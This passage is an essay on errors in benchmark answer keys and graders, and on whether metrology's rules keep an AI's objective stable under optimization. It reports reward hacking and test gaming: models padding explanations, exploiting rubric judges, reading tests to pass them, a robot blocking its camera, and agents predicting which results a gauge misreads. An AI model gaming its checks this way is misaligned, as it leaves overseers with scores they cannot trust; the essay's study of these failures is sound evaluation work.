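Nearly all of the weakest model's rejected answers are wrong, but when a model is right 98 per cent of the time, most of its rejected answers are right. By analogy with the workshop's 4:1 rule, a key that is wrong on 5 per cent of questions would be good enough only for models that get at least 20 per cent wrong.

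Correct answers alone can't raise the score above 95 per cent. A model that scores 97 must have given the key's wrong answer to at least 20 questions. Reinforcement learning can push a model towards these wrong answers, since it favours the higher-scoring of several attempts at each question. If every attempt at a faulty question is correct, they all score zero and training has nothing to reinforce. If one attempt repeats the key's error, training makes that error more likely. Once the model has mastered the sound questions, all its attempts at them score the same, so most of any remaining training signal comes from the faulty ones.

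The model might only memorise a few wrong answers, or it might learn what kinds of mistake answer-key authors tend to make, a habit it could carry over to new questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that training on flawed benchmarks risks reinforcing errors and penalising correct reasoning, though they did not test this by training a model.

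### Ranking two strong models

A wrong answer in the key lowers the scores of two accurate models by about the same amount, so it rarely changes their order. Faults in the marking program can change the order, because the program may reject a correct answer over how the model wrote it. Suppose a program rejects each correct answer with 5 per cent probability, independently for each model. On a test of 100 questions, one model answers 99 correctly and the other 98. Their scores differ by about 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the worse model scores higher 32 per cent of the time. If the models answer 60 and 40 correctly, the average difference is 19 points with a standard deviation of about 2, so the order almost never reverses.

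Ansari and colleagues found such a reversal on PHYBench, a set of physics problems. Its marking program measures how much the form of the model's formula differs from the key's. The key's answer for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P was √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, and got no marks. The table gives average scores over four attempts, before and after the researchers removed 13 faulty questions and changed the marking method.

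| Model | Original PHYBench (100 questions) | Corrected PHYBench (87 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

On the corrected test, the model that had been last came first. It led Gemini by one answer in 348, so this test can't reliably rank those two either.

### FrontierMath before and after its audit

Researchers were finding faulty answer keys well before models could outperform them. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller whose title described label errors in machine-learning test sets as "pervasive". In 2024, *FrontierMath*, by Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, introduced a benchmark of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate the paper compares to that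 of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. No model tested solved more than 2 per cent of the problems, so by the formula above, an error rate of 5 per cent would have lowered the best score by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Models then improved much faster than the key. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, released a new version. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42 per cent of the original 350. In Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, the errors affected 128 of 300 problems. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a mathematician who made no mistakes would have scored only 57 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50 per cent on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so it may have been close to the highest score that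 correct answers could earn.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, lists GPT-5.5 at about 35 per cent on the old Tier 4 and 72.5 per cent on the new one. Those two figures come from separate reports with wide margins of error, but a rise that large in an unchanged model probably came mostly from the corrections.

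The article also attributes the rise in the known error rate, from 5 to 42 per cent, to AI assistance in the later audit. The benchmark had grown by then, so the two rates don't cover quite the same problems. Still, any estimate of an answer key's quality depends on how subtle an error the auditor can detect.

### Experts who corrected their own solutions

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers where possible, so that a program wouldn't have to recognise equivalent formulas, and ran each AI agent once with web search and once without.

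GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues took these back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer was right. Its final score with web search was 49 out of 50, against 46 for Claude Opus 5.5. No agent solved the remaining problem, which asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve. The intended solution involves a play on the wording, so this miss depends partly on how one reads the question.

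Two other questions did not fully specify their conventions, and the researchers accepted each convention the agents had used. Ansari and colleagues found the same fault in a question from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. The question asks for an energy to three decimal places but doesn't specify which of two common ways of describing spin it uses. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. This is definitional uncertainty, like that of the metal sheet's thickness. The auditors repaired the question by writing out the missing formula.

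For four of the six benchmarks they audited, Ansari and colleagues gave physicists only the questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt in a preliminary run.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or key | Correct answer rejected by the program | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
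| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault in about 5 per cent of its apparent failures. Some of the key's mistakes were elementary. In HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, one author's solution had the correct algebra until the last line, which gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2.

### Tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks use automated tests in place of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified takes 500 real problems from open-source software and runs hidden tests on the code a model writes. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these problems and found serious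 faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.

About 82 of the problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. If their tests fail every correct solution and the other 418 problems are sound, a programmer who made no mistakes would score about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, and progress had slowed.

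GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later release of the software had introduced this parameter. In other tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced some of the original fixes, in some cases word for word. These models had been trained on parts of the key, which helped them on the questions where skill wasn't enough. This shows how a score can keep rising after correct work has stopped raising it, though it isn't evidence that rewarding a model against a faulty key teaches it errors.

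OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. That is more than the 70 per cent one would expect if every broken task rejected correct code, so some broken tasks must accept incorrect code or let a model pass by guessing correctly. Engineers judged that, in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the most common fault was tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix.

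### Checking only the disagreements

The easiest repair is to re-examine the questions on which a strong model disagrees with the key. As the first table showed, most of the visible errors are among the strong model's rejected answers. But this audit can only raise the model's score, because it skips the answers that the key accepted.

Suppose again that the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. On these, a model gives the right answer 40 times and repeats the key's mistake 10 times. On the other 950, it is right 910 times and wrong 40 times. It has answered 950 questions correctly, but its score is 920. Auditors who review all 80 rejected answers find 40 correct ones and raise the score to 960. The score, which was 3 percentage points too low, is now 1 point too high. The corrected key still contains the 10 mistakes that the model shares, so a rival that answers those questions correctly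 will lose marks.

Shared mistakes are especially likely if AI helped write the key. Some of the specialists in Chandra and colleagues' study used AI tools to solve their own problems. If an agent later made the same error as the tool, its answer would match the key, and a review of rejected answers would miss the error.

Deleting faulty questions introduces another bias. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of the 202 questions in HLE-Physics, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had already passed 104 of the remaining 116 in the preliminary run. Its average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. The smaller total can account for the whole rise, because 47.3 per cent of 202 questions is about 95.5, which would be 82 per cent of 116. The researchers reply that the model had often solved the deleted questions correctly, so the deletions didn't simply remove its failures. That is a fair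 defence of the deletions, but the corrected score doesn't measure how well the model would have done on sound versions of those questions.

Their other two audits are more convincing, because physicists reviewed every question they took on and repaired most of the faulty ones. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and similar matter, they found faults in 30, repaired 29 and deleted one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent under the same marking method. Full reviews take a lot of specialist work, however, and for CritPt the team could find specialists for only 56 of the 70 problems. A less laborious compromise would be to review all the rejected answers and a random sample of the accepted ones, then use the sample to estimate how many shared mistakes remain.

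### Panels and proof checkers

Experts sometimes disagree about why an answer was rejected. Of the 250 rejected answers in the physics audit, 196 went to two reviewers, who put 56 of them in different categories. In most of these cases, both reviewers found the model not at fault and disagreed only about whether the error lay in the question or the marking program. In 22 cases, or 11 per cent of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. That is about twice the rate of model errors the audit eventually found, so one reviewer's judgments would have been an unreliable measure of those errors. A third review settled each dispute. The reviewers had also seen a preliminary assessment written by an AI, which may have swayed some of them.

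Panels can grade work that has no short answer, such as a proof, but they need a threshold for correctness. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI, though reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The panel counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Some proofs were so close to this threshold that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

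A proof checker avoids both problems. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI published a formal proof with its solution. Unlike an answer key, a checker still works for more capable models, because it applies the same rules to every proof.

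The translation of the question can still be wrong. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. If someone carelessly typed in the ordinarily true claim that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers, it would become false, and an AI could correctly disprove it. Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős carries this risk. Volunteers and researchers had already put 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Epoch AI says that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain, and it is seeking further review. The method also works only for questions that someone can state as theorems, which excludes most software and much of physics.

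### Publishing the key's error rate

If the only available answer key has errors, its owner can publish the error rate next to the scores. When a key is wrong on a fraction k of the questions, a model's true accuracy lies between score − k and score + k. The upper end applies if the model answered all the faulty questions correctly and got no credit for them, and the lower end applies if it repeated every one of the key's mistakes. If k is 5 per cent, a model that scores 93 per cent has a true accuracy between 88 and 98 per cent. A second model that scores 95 per cent on the same key would not necessarily be more accurate.

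The owner has to estimate the error rate k from a random sample, since a sample of one model's failures would contain far too many faulty questions. Even in a random sample, 5 errors in 100 questions are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 11 per cent, and the auditors may also miss errors. FrontierMath's original estimate of 1 in 20 would have given GPT-5.5's score of about 35 per cent on the old Tier 4 a range of 30 to 40 per cent. The later audit corrected or deleted 38 per cent of the problems in that tier, and the model scored 72.5 per cent on the new version, which a margin of 38 points would only just have included.

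## Do metrology's rules keep an AI's objective stable?

An answer key published with its error rate resembles a micrometer supplied with a statement of its uncertainty. Metrologists have other habits that somebody writing an objective for an AI could copy. Written as rules, five of them are:

1. Put the requirement on the world, not on the reading.
2. Name the scale, the conditions and the method of measurement.
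3. Publish a decision rule, with a guard band for the gauge's uncertainty.
4. Require a gauge much finer than the tolerance.
5. When the gauge changes, work out each threshold again from its purpose.

Under these rules, the cleaning robot's owner might ask for at most 10 mg of dirt on each square metre of floor, because more than that sets off the owner's allergy. An inspector would collect the dirt with a standard wipe and weigh it. If this method had a standard uncertainty of 1 mg and the guard band were twice that, the inspector would accept readings up to 8 mg. A robot aiming for that level would clean for 9.8 minutes. With a method ten times as precise, the inspector would accept readings up to 9.8 mg and the robot would clean for 9.4 minutes. With a perfect method, it would clean for 9.3 minutes. Under the original instruction, the robot went from cleaning for 9.3 minutes to cleaning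 until its battery died when its sensor improved a hundredfold.

The rules work unusually well for dirt because its measured mass converges on a single number as instruments improve. Other AI objectives are harder to define this way.

### The rules in harder cases

Stating the requirement in terms of the world would change nothing for the epidemic policymaker, whose reward already referred to the world but left out the political cost. The rule can backfire for the diamond maker, because a goal about carbon atoms refers to the world only while the AI's model contains carbon atoms. Each time the model changes, the goal needs a reliable map from the old model to the new one. A goal about webcam pictures would survive any change in the AI's model of physics, though it is easy to cheat.

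Specifying the scale and conditions helps when the same words have several readings, as in the physics question that didn't specify how it described spin. It also helps with a side-effect penalty. If the designers list the 20 objects that count, including the vase, the robot will go around the vase no matter how much it learns about the air, but it can still ruin an object that isn't on the list without penalty.

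A supplier needs to know how the customer will test a part, but giving a coding agent the test method is riskier. An agent that can read the tests can write code that passes them without meeting the requirement, as some did in *ImpossibleBench*. Designers may therefore have to publish the requirement in full and keep part of the test private, which is rarely necessary for machined parts.

A guard band would do little for the robot that can ask a person before acting. Suppose the robot may act without asking only if it estimates the action's value to be at least two standard deviations above zero. With an estimate of 1, it would keep asking until its standard deviation fell to 0.5. Without the rule, and with a person who is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it stopped asking at about 0.58. Both thresholds depend on the robot's own estimate of its uncertainty, which a faulty model can get wrong.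 A workshop, by contrast, gets its figure for u by calibrating the gauge against an outside standard.

A guard band can lead a buyer to select the wrong model if the answer key is faulty. Suppose a buyer wants proof that a model answers at least 92 per cent of questions correctly, and the key is wrong on 5 per cent. The score might overstate the model's accuracy by as much as 5 points, so the buyer adds a 5-point guard band and requires a score of 97. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95 and fail, while a model could pass only by repeating many of the key's mistakes.

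Recalculating thresholds is useful if their purpose is defined independently of the gauge. Designers can check a new exploration grid against the game's score, and the tomato robot's new sensor against the original greenhouse examples. But someone other than the agent has to recalculate them, for the same reason that a customer wouldn't let a supplier reset the acceptance limits alone. The robot that can ask a person in effect resets its own threshold whenever its model of that person improves, and so asks less often.

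### Does the gauge have to be fine?

An experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the limits of requiring a finer gauge, which seems the safest of the five rules. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained language models of about 4 billion parameters to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool in use. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which ones determined any decision and score the model on whether it cited them.

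The researchers then trained the model on various degraded scores instead of this exact one, while still measuring the exact score. The model's exact score was 0.731 at the start.

| Score used in training | How often it prefers the worse of two explanations | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | never | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Can't distinguish three related features | 3% | 0.844 and 0.806 (two runs) |
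| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 21% | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |

The coarse score in the second row ignored a real distinction, but the model still learned a lot from it. The sufficiency score did the most harm. Citing an extra feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The training score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. When the score checked only the decision, nearly every answer soon got full marks, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

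The outcome depended mostly on whether the errors rewarded something the model could easily do more of. A ratio such as 4:1 doesn't measure this. Arunkumar and colleagues estimated it before training by applying each score to prepared explanations of known quality and counting how often the worse one scored higher. That check would be a useful addition to the fourth rule. But the result for the coarse score is tentative, because the two runs with the exact score differed by almost 0.07, enough to hide a modest loss. The sufficiency score did harm in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, though the amount varied.

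### Parts do not search for errors

The main objection to borrowing from metrology is that a shaft's diameter is independent of the micrometer's errors, while an AI's behavior may depend on the errors in its test. Nobody shaped the shaft by trying out forms until the micrometer gave a wrong reading, but an AI trained to pass a test may do something similar by trying out behaviors until one passes that shouldn't.

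Human manufacturers sometimes exploit measurement error too. When European inspectors check an appliance's energy use, they allow for differences between laboratories before declaring a breach. Like the guard band for a police radar, this allowance lies outside the limit to protect the innocent. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2282* (2016) records that some manufacturers used the allowance themselves, to make products comply or to advertise better performance. A firm might measure a refrigerator's yearly consumption and declare 5 per cent less, because inspectors allowed a 10 per cent difference. The European Commission responded by stating that the allowance is only for the authorities' checks.

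A calculation shows how much searching can achieve without any cheating of this kind. Suppose an AI proposes designs for a part, and all of them are slightly too large, with a true size one standard uncertainty u above the tolerance limit. The inspector uses a guard band of 2u, so a design passes only if its reading is at least 3u too low. For a single design with normally distributed error, the probability is

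Φ(−3) = 0.00135

If the AI tries 1,000 designs and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000 ≈ 0.74

Suppose the inspector buys a gauge with half the uncertainty and sets the guard band at twice the new u. The designs are the same size as before, so they are outside the limit by twice the new u, and a reading has to be too low by four times the new u for a design to pass. The probability of this is 0.00003 for one design and about 3 per cent for at least one of 1,000.

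| Designs tried | Chance that a bad one passes, original gauge | With half the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Halving the uncertainty makes each bad design about 43 times less likely to pass, but an AI that tries 43 times as many designs cancels the improvement.

If the agent improves and an independent gauge does not, a fixed guard band protects less and less, even if everyone follows the published rule. The figure of 0.00135 is correct for a design that nobody selected for its reading. To keep the risk at 3 per cent with the original gauge, the inspector would have to widen the guard band to 3u against 1,000 designs and about 4.4u against a million. With a guard band of 4.4u on the workshop's cruder gauge, the inspector could accept only readings from about 19.999 to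 20.001 mm, and a shaft of exactly 20.000 mm would fail 55 per cent of the time.

The inspector could limit the number of attempts instead. Drug companies face a rule of this kind. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a 1993 court decision involving Barr Laboratories requires them to investigate any result outside specification before they test again. But an agent with a good model of the gauge can run through the 1,000 designs internally and submit only the one it expects the gauge to misread, so the inspector sees just one design and one passing result.

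### When errors are shared or very large

The calculation assumes the errors on different designs are independent. If a badly set zero shifted every reading by the same unknown amount, all 1,000 designs would pass or fail together, and the chance that any passed would still be only 0.00135. A shared error becomes dangerous when it favours a recognisable kind of design, because an agent that discovers the pattern can use it every time. OIML's guide assumes the laboratory has already corrected every significant systematic error it knows of, but a search can also find errors the laboratory doesn't know of.

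Adding gauges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If three gauges with independent errors must all accept a design, the chance that at least one of 1,000 bad designs gets through falls from 74 per cent with one gauge to about two in a million. If the three always err together, it stays at 74 per cent. AI developers have tried the same remedy by combining reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that this reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger group of reward models averages out independent errors, and that training then converges on whatever bias the group shares.

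Disagreement within a group of reward models can also supply something like a guard band. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two versions. One uses the lowest score in the group, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that, in one summarisation test, a penalty for disagreement stopped the true score from falling as training continued. The penalty may also have steered the model away from good but unfamiliar summaries, much as a guard band makes a workshop scrap some good shafts.

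A guard band doesn't help much if the gauge occasionally makes enormous errors. If each reading has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a glitch that shows a perfect size, an agent with 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one, however strict the acceptance limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if an item's error is independent of its true value, and very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the average true value of accepted items approaches that of items chosen at random as the acceptance threshold rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that when very large errors and very large true values are both rare, dependence doesn't change the kind of effect that selection has.

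### What happens in training

Training a model against a fixed judge is a search of this kind, repeated over many steps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, one AI judge awarded marks by checking each answer against a list of written criteria. Three stronger models re-examined the answers, and the researchers counted a mark as wrong if all three rejected it.

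With a weak judge, 39 per cent of newly won marks in medicine were wrongly awarded at the first check and 65 per cent at the last. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The stronger judge therefore helped a great deal, but it still awarded a steady share of the new marks wrongly.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak judge. At all three sizes, the share of wrong marks in medicine started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. In this test, exploitation worsened with longer training but not with model size. The three models are close in ability by present standards, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of size over a wider range.

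About a third of the wrong marks occurred because a criterion required two things and the judge accepted just one. Somebody following the second rule could split such criteria before training. The strong judge made nearly the same mix of mistakes, which suggests that careful wording and a better judge don't substitute for each other.

An agent that gets better at the task itself gives the gauge fewer bad results to catch. Suppose every good design passes, and a bad one passes with probability 0.00135. If a share g of the agent's designs are good, the share of accepted designs that are good is

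g/(g + 0.00135(1 − g))

The figure is 98.8 per cent for an agent that produces a good design one time in ten, and 43 per cent for an agent that produces one only one time in 1,000. More attempts make it more likely that at least one design passes, but they don't change either percentage.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's tests, then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed. Programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often, and some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, however many attempts they made. When the researchers penalized each faulty program that passed the benchmark's tests, the best number of attempts was often below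 ten. Even the strongest coding agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had some gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

A model's initial behaviour also matters. In simulations reported in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), every run began with the checking program accepting two thirds of the responses. The runs differed in their initial share of hacks, which are wrong responses that the program accepts. When that share was 50 per cent, acceptance rose throughout training while correctness fell, but when it was 10 per cent, both rose. Two agents can therefore have the same reading on a gauge even though further training will make only one of them less accurate.

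### Agents that change what the gauge has to judge

A micrometer works the same way whatever shaft the workshop makes next, but an AI can affect its gauge directly, as the robot did by holding its hand in front of the camera. No allowance for random error covers that. An AI can also affect the gauge just by learning, because training changes the kind of behaviour the gauge has to assess.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robots, explains how training can invalidate a calibrated margin. Engineers collect attempts with known outcomes, find the error that the judge exceeds only 5 per cent of the time, and add it to later scores as a margin. The 5 per cent rate is guaranteed as long as later attempts come from the same pool. If training makes attempts whose error exceeds the margin ten times as common relative to the rest, the margin fails on 34 per cent of attempts.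 Engineers can recalibrate continually, but the 5 per cent rate is then guaranteed only in the long run, not after any particular number of attempts.

The survey makes a distinction that was never necessary in the workshop. Good average accuracy is enough when a judge chooses among attempts that nobody made with the judge in mind. But a judge that supplies a training reward, or decides whether a robot may act, must have no exploitable weak spot, because the search will concentrate on it.

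### Objectives without an agreed quantity

Someone has to decide what to measure before the third or fourth rule can apply. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the written criteria, but preferred the original model's when they compared overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A more precise judge would have confirmed the gain in completeness without settling how much completeness should count.

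Other objectives have values that aren't numbers. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that the standard guides don't define uncertainty for categories with no natural order, such as types of land cover. If a satellite system gives a pixel a 60 per cent chance of being forest, 30 per cent grassland and 10 per cent water, the result has no average or standard deviation. Bilson and colleagues propose reporting all the probabilities and summaries derived from them. A designer could then set a guard band by requiring a probability of at least 95 per cent for "forest" before an agent acts.

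The framework is a sensible extension, but it takes the list of categories as given. If a better satellite could distinguish natural forest from plantations, the old requirement would not determine whether plantations count as forest. Bilson and colleagues also explain that the existing guide to conformity doesn't fully cover a trained classifier because it assumes a fixed rule and threshold, whereas a classifier's training data and choice of model add uncertainty.

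An objective may also combine many requirements. According to OIML's guide, its concepts extend to several quantities, but applying them this way can be demanding. If an assistant has to meet ten independent requirements and has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent overall, it would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of meeting each. The calculation doesn't show which requirement should give way when two conflict.

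### Measurement science in AI evaluation

Metrologists and AI researchers have begun to work together on evaluating AI systems. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) complains that the field makes little use of metrology and produces results that nobody can compare. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid, and that some omit error bars.

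NIST has since published guidance that corresponds to parts of the second and third rules. One document, which NIST describes as preliminary, covers good practice for automated benchmarks. Another, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), offers statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how hard each question is. NIST illustrates the approach with results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarises a draft from August 2026, which proposes that organisations build their own sets of tests around the concepts they want to measure.

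The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's metrology institute, leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes a programme that includes methods for defining what an evaluation measures and for quantifying uncertainty. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the official notice, Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*.

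Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) have already tied a decision to this kind of uncertainty in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. They trained models to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. They trained the same design many times and judged it by the level that 95 per cent of the trained models exceeded, because a user gets one model and not the average. One design passed comfortably on its average, but its weakest models did far worse than chance. The group also tested old models 34 months later, with a newer phone and a different person carrying it. Over 299 repeated trainings, 95 per cent of the models had a precision above 0.39, about 16 times what guessing would give. Here, too, richer sensing was not automatically an advantage, since adding data on the phone's orientation made the models worse under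 changed conditions.

Some researchers doubt that physical metrology is the right model. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement, in which people first have to debate what a concept means and then whether a test captures it. They want those affected to take part in the first debate. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), computer scientists tend to ask whether a system meets a predefined metric, while social scientists ask whether the metric represents the concept at all. A laboratory could state the uncertainty of a "fairness" score precisely without establishing that the score represents fairness.

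The two camps agree more than this suggests. Keller and colleagues list the same concern among their open questions, giving the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy on maths problems but whose users claim it measures mathematical reasoning. Perrier wants physical metrology for hardware and methods closer to psychological testing for behaviour such as scheming. He also notes that retraining changes AI systems, so a repeated measurement may give a different result even if the gauge has no error.

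Nearly all of this work describes finished systems, and an accurate description may become inaccurate once a system is optimized against it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. That is right for a system that hasn't adapted to the measurement, but if it has, the margin must also allow for how hard the system searched for ways to score well.

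### An experiment that would test the rules

Nobody appears to have published a test of these five rules as objectives for agents of increasing ability. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the model's size and kept the judge fixed, but they had no exact record of the truth and no guard band. Arunkumar and colleagues had an exact record of the truth but used only small models. *No Free Checker* reports that robotics has no shared benchmark yet that measures how far a policy can exploit its judge.

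A suitable experiment would use a task whose true result a program can calculate, such as the explanations of security decisions or a simulated floor with a known amount of dirt. Researchers would give agents the same task under four objectives:

- a goal about the reading, such as "no dirt detected"
- a limit on the true quantity, with the gauge's readings taken at face value
- the same limit with a guard band of 2u
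- all five rules, with people recalculating the thresholds after each change of gauge

The researchers would then vary the agent and the gauge separately. The agents could range from small models to the strongest available, with between one and 10,000 attempts at each task, and some could see the gauge's past readings. The gauges could have three levels of uncertainty, with errors that are independent in some runs and shared in others. For each combination, the researchers would record the true result, the share of accepted results that fall outside the limits, and the share of good results that the gauge rejects. An objective is stable if the true result stays within its limits as either the agent or the gauge improves.

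The table of designs gives a baseline for agents that search blindly. If the gauge's errors are independent and an agent submits 1,000 results that are all 1u outside the limit, at least one should pass about 74 per cent of the time. An agent that gets a result passed much more often, or with far fewer submissions, has learned to predict the gauge's errors. The researchers would need about 750 tasks in each condition to reliably distinguish a rate of 3 per cent from one of 6 per cent.

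A second stage could use tasks with no exact answer, such as medical advice. The researchers could borrow a measure from *No Free Checker* and divide the improvement in the score from a panel of judges not used in training by the improvement in the training judge's score. If the panel's score rises by 0.12 and the training judge's by 0.30, the ratio is 0.4. The panel should include judges who define good advice differently from the training judge, because a panel that shared its definition could confirm a gain that other people would reject.

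The rules would fail the test if agents with many attempts broke the limit as often under all five rules as under the plain limit. They would also fail if the gauge met its stated risk only by rejecting nearly everything, as the workshop's gauge would if its guard band were wide enough for a million designs.
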